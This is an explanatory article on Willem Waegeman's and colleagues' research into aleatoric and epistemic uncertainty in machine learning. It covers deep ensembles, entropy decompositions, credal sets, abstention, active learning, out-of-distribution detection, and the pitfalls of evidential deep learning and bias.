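# Willem Waegeman's work on uncertainty in machine learning and what it means for reliable and safe AI

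## The two kinds of uncertainty and how they are measured

A machine-learning model learns from examples to make predictions, and most models attach a probability to each one, such as an 83% chance that a photograph shows a keyboard or a 20% chance of rain. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far people should rely on these probabilities. Willem Waegeman, a professor at Ghent University in Belgium, lists this subject first on his *Research* page, before models that predict many things at once and applications in the life sciences. With Eyke Hüllermeier, a computer scientist now at LMU Munich, he wrote *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021; first version 2019), a survey that researchers still cite for its definitions. It explains two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability combines, and reviews methods for distinguishing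 them.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman were motivated partly by safety. They wanted trustworthy uncertainty estimates above all in fields such as medicine, where a patient cares about the reliability of her own test result more than the test's average reliability. They cited the first death of a driver in a self-driving car, which happened after 130 million miles of testing, in circumstances so rare that the car's designers had little information about them. They also showed two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with probabilities of 83% and 88%.

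The survey's own pair of examples makes the distinction plain. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and recording another thousand tosses would not help, because even the best model of the coin gives each side a probability of one half. Now ask someone who speaks no Swahili whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". That person may also give each answer one half, yet a dictionary settles the matter at once. (It means "head".)

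The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data of the same kind cannot remove it. The Swahili word is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model could reduce. The total uncertainty in a prediction includes both kinds. A weather forecaster faces aleatoric uncertainty when she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and epistemic uncertainty when 20% is her best guess from limited records.

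The difference matters in the many decisions where a system can decline to answer or collect more data first, because more data would help with the word but never with the coin. Someone who must bet right now bets the same way on both. Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, often argue for this reason that one probability is enough, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant the point for forced decisions.

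### Where the uncertainty comes from

The survey deals with supervised learning, in which a learner receives inputs paired with their correct outcomes. The learner searches a class of models, such as all straight lines or all settings of a particular neural network, for one that makes few errors on those examples.

Two patients with identical test results can fare differently, so even a learner that knew the exact probability of every outcome could not predict the outcome with certainty. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the learner does not know those exact probabilities, for two reasons. First, the model class may not contain the true relationship. If the relationship is a curve, for example, even the best straight line cannot match it exactly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt about the choice of class "model uncertainty". Second, the learner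 may not find the best model in its class, because it has seen only a limited number of examples. They call the gap between the learned model and the best one in its class "approximation uncertainty".

Waegeman has since used these terms differently. In Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), *Position*, "approximation error" means the gap between the best model in the class and the truth, which the survey classifies as model uncertainty. In the newer paper, "model uncertainty" is broader and also includes the systematic errors that training introduces.

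More examples shrink approximation uncertainty, and in the limit a sound learning method finds the best model in its class. But more examples don't help if the class excludes the true model. A larger class may include it, but then it takes more data to settle on a model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with points on a plane, where each model is a rectangle that labels the points inside it positive and those outside negative. If the class contains only upright rectangles, all those that fit the examples may give a new point the same label. If the class also includes tilted rectangles, those that fit the same examples can give the new point different labels.

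Deep neural networks are a rich model class that can approximate almost any relationship, so the survey treats their model uncertainty as negligible and identifies approximation uncertainty as the likely problem, especially where examples are sparse. Waegeman's later work on bias qualifies this. For narrower classes, according to the survey, there is no practical way to measure model uncertainty, because that would require weighing every class that somebody might have chosen. In practice, nearly everyone assumes that the chosen class is right.

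### A boundary that moves

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends partly on how the learning problem is set up. For example, two classes of object may overlap when the learner measures only one feature of each object. In the region of overlap, the outcome looks random, and more examples with the same single measurement will not help. If the learner also measures a second feature, the classes may separate cleanly, which removes the aleatoric uncertainty. But the learner now has to fit a model in two dimensions, which takes more data, so its epistemic uncertainty goes up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute. Each has a definite meaning only for a given set of inputs, possible outcomes, model class and data-generating process.

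In *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) consider a pendulum whose exact starting position is unknown. If we treat that position as a fixed number that was measured badly, the uncertainty is epistemic, because a better sensor would reduce it. The uncertainty is aleatoric if we instead treat the position as the result of a person letting go of the pendulum slightly differently each time.

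Sometimes nobody can tell from the data which description fits. In a talk, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2022) showed a series of numbers that looks like noise but follows a fixed rule. It begins 116, 304, 194, 341, 224, and each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the whole series without error, though others would probably attribute the uncertainty to chance. A developer who calls a model's remaining errors irreducible is therefore making a claim about the features and the model class as well as about the world, and a new measurement can overturn it.

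### What a single probability leaves out

An ordinary neural network has one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it outputs one probability for each class. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that such a learner has zero epistemic uncertainty by construction, however little data it has seen. Its probabilities describe randomness in the outcome but don't indicate how firmly the data support them.

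Bayesian methods do better at first, because they keep many candidate models and weight each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. But they usually then average the candidates' predictions, which hides the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin whose bias may be unknown. The averaged prediction for heads is one half both when a learner knows nothing about the bias, and so treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally probable, and when it has established beyond doubt that the coin is fair.

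The remedy is to keep the whole spread of possible predicted probabilities instead of averaging them. This spread is a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over probabilities, and it expresses doubt about the prediction. It puts all its weight on 0.5 for the coin that is certainly fair and spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin.

The standard way to get such a spread with neural networks is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They train several networks, five by default, each on the entire training set. The networks differ because each starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and researchers interpret their disagreement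 as epistemic uncertainty. The DeepMind team also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, but performance got worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Ensembles stay small because every member requires a full training run. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues put the usual size at five to ten in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022).

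### Splitting the total

To turn a spread of predictions into separate amounts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, most researchers use Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a set of probabilities p(y) it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. The split, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman take from work by Depeweg and colleagues in 2018, goes as follows for an ensemble:

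- total uncertainty = the entropy of the members' average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of the members' own entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total minus aleatoric

The reasoning behind the middle line is that choosing one member removes all doubt about which model to use, so any entropy left in its prediction must represent randomness in the outcome. Since nobody knows which member to choose, the formula averages over all of them. The remaining difference is never negative, and it is zero only when all the members give the same prediction. Information theorists call it mutual information, which is how much seeing the true outcome would reveal, on average, about which model is right.

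Two members and a coin are enough to see the formula work.

| Heads, member 1 | Heads, member 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both members give heads a probability of 0.5, they agree that the coin is fair, and the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each member describes a fairly predictable coin, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from their disagreement. A user who saw only the average could not tell these two ensembles apart.

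The calculation doesn't use the true probability, so two networks that agree on 0.9 produce an epistemic uncertainty of zero even if the real chance of heads is 0.2. Much of the later criticism of these estimates starts from this problem.

For numerical predictions, such as a temperature, variance replaces entropy. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' predicted variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their central predictions. If one network forecasts 10 degrees and another 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4, and the total is 5.

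Entropy is one of several possible measures. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define both kinds of uncertainty using a loss, which is a penalty for bad predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss a learner should expect even if it knew the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the additional loss it should expect because it doesn't know them. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy formula. Squared loss gives the ensemble whose members predict 0.9 and 0.1 a total uncertainty of 0.5, of which 0.18 is aleatoric and 0.32 epistemic. The epistemic share is therefore 64%, compared with 53% under entropy, for the same predictions. An epistemic uncertainty of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

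### Can a probability express ignorance?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman had a deeper worry that changing the penalty does not address. Because probabilities must add up to one, giving weight to a new possibility means taking it away from others, and so making a claim about them too. People usually express complete ignorance by giving every possibility the same weight, but they would describe a fair coin the same way. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already objected that knowing that chances are equal is different from not knowing what they are.

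Equal weights can also imply knowledge that nobody has. Suppose we know only that a cube's sides are between 1 and 2 centimetres long. If we give equal weight to every length, there is a 50% probability that the side is under 1.5 centimetres, which is the same as the volume being under about 3.4 cubic centimetres. If we instead give equal weight to every volume from 1 to 8 cubic centimetres, the probability of that same event is 34%. The two calculations disagree even though they start from the same lack of knowledge.

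Second-order distributions have the same problem. A uniform distribution over every possible chance of heads is the usual way to represent knowing nothing about a coin, yet the entropy formula gives it an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.28 bits, about half of what it gives the two members that predicted 0.9 and 0.1. Hüllermeier has remarked that the quantity measures conflict among the candidate predictions more than it measures ignorance.

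Sets are simpler, because the more candidates someone cannot rule out, the less that person knows. This is why the survey discusses credal sets at such length. A credal set is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached. A learner might report, for example, only that the chance of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9. One of the measures that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe takes the highest entropy in the set as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero for a coin that is certainly fair, and one full bit for a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, a result that the even spread did not produce.

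Representing uncertainty with sets has its own difficulty, which the survey takes from a critique by Lassiter. If a learner's set includes every conceivable starting belief, some of those beliefs will be too extreme for any evidence to shift. Updating every belief on the data can then leave the set much the same, so that the learner never learns anything. The learner therefore has to start with some assumptions, which means its set no longer expresses complete ignorance.

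Most researchers still use distributions. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software package for uncertainty estimation. They describe second-order distributions as the most prominent approach, deep ensembles as the standard baseline and the entropy split as still standard practice despite the criticism. They knew of no earlier software library that offered credal sets.

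## Using the distinction to abstain, choose data and spot unfamiliar inputs

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that when a system is not forced to decide, the kind of uncertainty affects what it should do next. High aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to hedge, and high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to get more data or pass the case to someone who knows more.

### Declining to answer

The simplest kind of abstention is the reject option, which lets a classifier return no label. A developer sets it up by assigning rewards, for example 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.7 for declining. If the most probable class has a probability of 0.6, answering earns 0.6 on average and declining earns 0.7, so the classifier should decline.

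That throws away information when the classifier has narrowed the answer down to a few classes. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019), which Waegeman co-wrote, gives the example of a doctor, who would rather have a short list of possible diseases than one unreliable diagnosis. The paper's classifier returns the set of classes with the highest expected utility. A set's utility is zero if it leaves out the true class and g(s) if it includes it, where s is the number of classes in the set and g(s) shrinks as s grows. The expected utility is therefore g(s) times the probability that the set contains the true class.

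A common choice is g(s) = 1.6/s − 0.6/s², which gives rewards of 1, 0.65 and 0.467 for one, two and three classes. Suppose diseases A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Set | Probability that it contains the truth | Reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.585 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.467 | 0.467 |

The classifier returns A and B. The table leaves out sets such as A and C because the best set of any given size always consists of the most probable classes. So with K classes, the classifier only has to check K sets, although the number of possible sets grows exponentially with K. Mortier and colleagues also proved that for most of the usual rewards, the search can stop as soon as the expected utility starts to fall.

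The reward for a set of s classes has to be higher than 1/s, which is the average reward for guessing at random among them. Suppose a problem has a hundred classes, ten of which have a probability of 0.1 each. With a reward of exactly 1/s, predicting the set of ten has an expected utility of 0.1, the same as predicting any one of its members, so the set has no advantage. Under the formula above, its expected utility is 0.154.

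Beyond that minimum, choosing the reward means judging how much less useful a longer list is to the user. Another common choice, g(s) = 2.2/s − 1.2/s², gives a reward of 0.8 for a pair. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the single most likely class has the higher expected reward under the first formula (0.7 against 0.585), but the top pair does under the second (0.72 against 0.7).

Both calculations treat the probabilities as correct. The classifier would return A and B whether the figures 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 came from a million patients or from twenty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that nearly all such methods use a single estimated distribution and so respond only to aleatoric uncertainty. Credal sets are one way to include epistemic uncertainty. A credal classifier drops a class only if some other class is more probable under every distribution in the set, so it can return more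 classes when greater epistemic uncertainty makes the set larger.

In conformal prediction, the developer first decides how often the set must contain the true label, say 95% of the time, and the method makes the sets as large as that requires. It attaches each candidate label to the new input and computes a strangeness score, such as the distance to training examples with the same label. Then it calculates what share of all the examples, including the new one, score at least as high. If the share is below 5%, it drops the label. The 95% guarantee holds for any strangeness score, though a badly chosen score produces needlessly large sets. The guarantee requires that the order of the examples carry no information, a condition that fails when the data drift over time.

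The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If nine in ten patients are routine cases whose sets contain the true disease 95% of the time, the sets for the remaining patients can contain it just 45% of the time and the overall figure is still 90%. Hofman and colleagues measured this gap on datasets in which several people had labelled each item, using their votes as a stand-in for the true probabilities. On one dataset, MiceBone, four conformal methods with a 90% target all achieved about 90% overall, but they reached 90% for only 74% to 79% of the individual inputs.

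Conformal prediction does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. A prediction set containing two diseases may mean that the diseases look alike, or that the training data included few patients like this one.

### How researchers score abstention

Researchers can't check most uncertainty estimates directly, because a dataset normally records one outcome for each input and not the probability of that outcome. Instead, they test whether the estimates are useful for a task. For abstention, they sort the test inputs by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones and measure accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every share of removed inputs gives an accuracy-rejection curve, and the area under the curve is the method's score.

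In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier worked out which ordering of inputs is best, meaning that it gives the smallest area under the curve, when the curve plots average loss. The input with the lowest uncertainty counts towards every average on the curve, while the one with the highest counts only when the classifier answers everything. With three inputs, the weights are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, then 0.83, then 0.33. The area is smallest when the inputs with the lowest expected loss get the largest weights. Total uncertainty is the learner's estimate of that expected loss, provided that the uncertainty measure uses the same loss as the curve, so it is the best criterion for abstention. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone would keep inputs whose outcomes are like tosses of a well-studied fair coin, which the classifier gets wrong half the time.

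They tested the result on forest-cover data with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. For each of three losses, the matching measure of total uncertainty gave the best rejection curve. The result also casts doubt on many earlier comparisons, including some by Hüllermeier and Sale themselves, that used rejection curves to judge measures of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

Rejection curves depend only on the order of the inputs. Dividing every uncertainty by ten would leave the score unchanged, so a method can score perfectly on this test while its numbers are far too low. This matters when a method uses the numbers themselves, as the set calculation does. If an overconfident classifier reported 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for the three diseases above, it would still rank them correctly, but the set calculation would return only A.

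Even as a test of ranking, abstention does little to distinguish the methods. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and most of the scores were within 0.03 of each other. Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, also on ImageNet, found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive. Some methods did beat it, including ones that used second-order distributions and ones that used credal sets. Evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output a second-order distribution directly, consistently did worse than the ordinary network. A developer who only wants a classifier to skip its likely errors therefore gains little from separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

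### Choosing which examples to label

Labels are often expensive, since a specialist may have to read every scan, for example. In active learning, the learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, selects more examples to be labelled, retrains and repeats the process. The usual rule is to pick the inputs with the most uncertain predictions. But some of those predictions are uncertain because the outcomes are random, and another label for such an input improves the learner very little. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, proposed picking the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty instead.

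Their measure applies to problems with two classes. For a learner that predicts from nearby labelled examples, it works as follows. Every possible chance θ of a positive outcome gets a plausibility, which is the likelihood of the nearby labels under θ divided by their likelihood under the best-fitting θ. The support for the positive class is the highest value, over all θ, of the smaller of two numbers: the plausibility of θ and 2θ − 1. Support is therefore high only if some plausible θ strongly favours the class. The negative class gets its support in the same way, with 1 − 2θ. Then

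- epistemic uncertainty = the smaller of the two supports
- aleatoric uncertainty = 1 minus the larger of the two supports

An evenly divided neighbourhood shows the difference from entropy.

| Nearby labels (positive, negative) | Entropy (bits) | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10, 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100, 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The usual rule ranks these three neighbourhoods equally. The epistemic rule selects the first for further labelling, because the two examples there provide very little evidence.

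Nguyen and colleagues tried the rule on eight small datasets of 197 to 1,372 examples and let the learner request labels for 30% of the data. With the neighbourhood classifier, picking by epistemic uncertainty gave the highest accuracy and picking by aleatoric uncertainty the lowest, with the usual rule and random choice in between. The gains over the usual rule were modest but fairly consistent, and decision trees gave similar results. With logistic regression, a simple linear model, the epistemic rule was no better than the usual one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the linear assumption is so restrictive that a few examples remove most of the epistemic uncertainty.

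If one member of an ensemble gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.6, the entropy formula gives a nonzero epistemic uncertainty, even though both members predict heads. In later work, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier tested a measure based on zero-one loss, which counts errors. This measure is zero whenever all the members agree on the most probable class. On handwritten digits and two sets of medical images, picking examples by this measure needed fewer labels than picking by the epistemic measures based on entropy or squared loss. However, this comparison was between epistemic measures, so it does not show that epistemic uncertainty is the right thing to use.

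The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues made a wider comparison, with much less favourable results. On two datasets of tabular data, they started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary network that picked the inputs whose top two classes were closest in probability, and most failed to beat one that picked at random. Selecting by total uncertainty consistently worked better than selecting by epistemic uncertainty, perhaps because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels help to place the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ensembles did clearly better, but mainly because they predict better however the examples are chosen. Ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples matched a single network trained on examples it had selected.

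The 2019 experiments used far fewer labels, so epistemic uncertainty may be a useful guide only when the learner knows very little. Another explanation, from Hofman and colleagues, is that the principle is sound but the estimates of epistemic uncertainty are not good enough for it to help.

### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data, such as an X-ray from a new type of machine or a photograph of an animal from none of the known classes. Training data do little to constrain a flexible model's predictions in regions without examples, so one approach is to estimate how densely the data cover each region and treat low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

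Density also lets a classifier abstain in two distinguishable ways. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a scheme by Hechtlinger and colleagues that fits a separate density model to each class. If the input has a high density under exactly one model, the classifier returns that class. If the density is high under several, the classes overlap and the outcome is too random to predict, so the classifier returns all of those classes. If the density is low under every model, the training data contained nothing similar, so the classifier returns the empty set.

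It is hard to decide how low the density must be for an input to count as unfamiliar. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they don't show where to put the threshold, and estimating a density well takes a lot of data. The survey also warns that under a sudden change, assessing the uncertainty can be as impossible as making the prediction. For example, a statistician can calculate from repeated tosses how uncertain a coin's bias is. But if somebody may swap the coin at any moment, or a new outcome such as "invalid toss" may appear, the earlier tosses no longer support that calculation.

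Another approach uses disagreement within an ensemble, on the theory that its members agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on others. The standard score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Like the rejection curve, it depends only on how the inputs are ranked. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, ran them on images from three other datasets, and calculated epistemic uncertainty with each of the three losses.

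| Unfamiliar images | Entropy | Squared loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The zero-one measure was the best of the three for active learning but is clearly the worst here, because it ignores differences in confidence among members that choose the same class. Those differences help to reveal an unfamiliar image. A developer therefore has to choose a measure that suits the task.

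Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs at all. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of the dog features, the classifier may confidently label it a dog. Its uncertainty is about which known label fits, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires determining whether any of them fits. A familiar photograph that shows several objects also has an uncertain label, so a detector that relies on uncertainty could mistake it for an unfamiliar input.

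They measured the consequences with 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images as familiar, the detectors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average. These detectors used the uncertainty of a single network. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right quantity either, because it falls to zero with unlimited training data, yet unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with three classes, they put a distribution over the weights of a network's last layer, and detection got worse as they added familiar images.

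That experiment used a linear last layer, and enough familiar images will fix its weights and therefore its predictions for every input. The survey's illustrations show that versions of a more flexible model can fit the training data equally well and still differ where there are no data. Some useful disagreement may therefore remain as the training data grow. The 2026 benchmark gives this some support. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network when ImageNet was the familiar data and very different images were the unfamiliar data. Evidential methods were again among the worst.

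Density has a similar problem, according to Li and colleagues, because a good model of the familiar data can be a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. If familiar values cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, with the same spread, an accurate density model ranks −2 as more suspicious than 1, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. A model centred on a very large negative number fits the data badly but ranks every value correctly, because its density falls as values rise and higher values are more likely to be unfamiliar. The best density model for detection depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which the developer usually doesn't know.

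Adding an "anything else" class has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but could not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Whether the two estimates differ in practice

Returning several classes for randomness and an empty set for ignorance makes sense only if a method can distinguish the two. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing the aleatoric and epistemic estimates that the entropy formula produces from the same second-order distribution. Images that scored high on one kind of uncertainty nearly always scored high on the other. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 (where 1 means identical order) for all 12 methods that produce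 such distributions. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them. But Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45, using a related decomposition. They got much closer to separating the two kinds of uncertainty by combining two unrelated estimators. For epistemic uncertainty, they used the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used the output of an ordinary network. The correlation between these estimates was only 0.15. The distance measure also detected artificially corrupted images better than all the other methods, but they had tuned it on corruptions of exactly that severity. Its lead disappeared when they made the corruptions one level stronger.

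## Why a model's estimate of its own ignorance can be wrong

When two estimates are this closely correlated, at least one of them probably doesn't measure what its name suggests. Since 2022, Waegeman and his co-authors have investigated why, beginning with evidential deep learning. Its appeal over deep ensembles is that it needs only one training run. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, instead of one probability. These define a Beta distribution, a common second-order distribution, which has a mean of α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as the two numbers grow. Users interpret a wide distribution as high epistemic uncertainty.

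The network has to learn the right width from data that contain only outcomes. Ordinary networks can learn probabilities from such data because some losses, such as squared loss, are lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that the usual evidential losses are not lowest on average when the width is right.

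### A loss that favours certainty

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10. If a model gives heads a chance of θ, its average squared loss over the ten tosses is

0.7(1 − θ)² + 0.3θ² = 0.21 + (θ − 0.7)².

Most evidential classifiers average this loss over the second-order distribution, which gives

0.21 + (mean − 0.7)² + variance,

where the mean and variance are those of the distribution. Any spread adds to the loss, so the best distribution is a point mass at 0.7, with a loss of 0.21. A Bayesian who began with equal weight on every θ would end up with a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.017. That is a sensible response to ten tosses, but its loss is higher, at 0.228. The formula is the same for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, so this loss favours complete certainty after 10 tosses just as it does after 10,000.

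Other evidential methods average first and then compute the loss of the mean prediction. The variance drops out of the formula, so the loss doesn't determine the spread. For example, a Beta distribution with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, has the same loss as one with α = 7,000 and β = 3,000, which is concentrated tightly around 0.7, because both have a mean of 0.7.

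Developers therefore add a regulariser, here a penalty that grows as the distribution departs from uniform, and choose its strength, λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and found the distribution with the lowest penalised loss. They then measured its entropy, which ranges from 0 for a point mass to about 10 for a uniform distribution.

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
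|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

An entropy of 4.9 can result from 1,000 tosses with a weak penalty or 100,000 with a strong one. The figures fall from left to right because the penalty applies only once to the whole dataset. In the losses the paper analyses, the penalty applies to every training example, so more data never outweigh it. Bengs and colleagues proved that a weak enough penalty still produces a point mass at any sample size, and that a strong enough one stops the distribution from ever settling on the true chance.

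Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then looked for a better loss and concluded that none seems to exist for either classification or numerical predictions. For example, suppose one person is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.7, while another thinks it is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. Both expect heads on 70% of tosses. If a loss compares a reported distribution with the outcome of a toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both people. The loss therefore cannot encourage the first person to report a narrow distribution and the second to report a wide one.

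Training the width directly would require observing true probabilities, which nobody can do. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level needs a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which probabilities are plausible. The prior influences the learner's uncertainty estimate.

### A standard for comparison

Without a loss to define the right width, researchers need another standard. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed a reference distribution. They draw many training sets from the same source, train an ordinary network on each, and record how much the predictions for a given input vary. This variation measures how much a prediction depends on which examples were in the training set. They don't consider it the one true measure, because it also depends on the network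 and the training method.

Waegeman and his colleagues tested evidential networks on an artificial problem with a single input, x, and compared the networks' distributions with a reference built from 100 training sets. Networks trained on the loss averaged over the distribution, with no penalty, gave almost a point mass at every x. Adding a penalty widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for values of x outside the range of the training data. The gap remained fairly large at all six penalty strengths they tried, from 0 to 0.5.

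Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples. With the loss of the mean prediction, α and β varied widely from run to run. With the averaged loss, both parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty greatly reduced both problems, but it did so by fixing the total epistemic uncertainty across the training examples, which they call an "uncertainty budget". Training then determines only how that total is divided among the inputs.

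### Bias that looks like noise

Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over a network's weights, get their spread by comparing different models, so they avoid the problem with the loss. Jiménez and colleagues argue in an ICML 2026 position paper that these methods are incomplete for other reasons.

If you train the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh dataset and from new random weights, its predictions for one input will scatter around an average. Bias is the systematic gap between that average and the truth. Part of the scatter is data uncertainty, which comes from having seen one training set rather than another. The rest is procedural uncertainty, which comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights. All three are epistemic, because better data or better training could reduce them. But comparing the networks' predictions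 reveals only the scatter, so it can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

Bias also inflates the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. For a numerical outcome y, the network outputs a mean m and a variance v, and training minimises the average of

(y − m)²/(2v) + ½ log v.

For a fixed m, this is lowest when v equals the average squared distance between the outcomes and m. Therefore

expected reported variance = true variance + (true mean − predicted mean)².

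If the true variance is 0.01 and the network's predicted mean is off by 0.5, its variance estimate will be 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. A developer would think the outcome is 26 times as noisy as it is, and might wrongly decide that more data could not help. But the equation treats the predicted mean as fixed. If a network has memorised its training outcomes, its predictions are close to all of them, so its variance estimate can be too low instead.

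On this point the position paper differs from the 2021 survey, which treated model uncertainty as negligible for deep networks. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the best possible network can match the truth, but training on limited data does not find that network. Developers restrain training, for example by stopping it early or keeping the weights small, so that the network does not fit the noise. This makes networks trained on different data more alike but also increases their bias. An uncertainty estimate based on disagreement among these networks therefore falls, and it does not include the added bias.

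An experiment with artificial data demonstrates this. The true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise in the left part of the range, and is simple with high noise in the right part. An ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the oscillations, yet its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low and its estimate of the noise was much too high. More data lowered the epistemic estimate even where the predictions remained badly wrong.

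### What ensembles leave out

All the members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty, which comes from randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. It leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having one particular dataset. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues extended the reference distribution so that the dataset and the random start both vary. They drew 20 artificial datasets, trained 10 networks on each, and compared the variance of the 200 predictions with the epistemic variance estimates from various methods.

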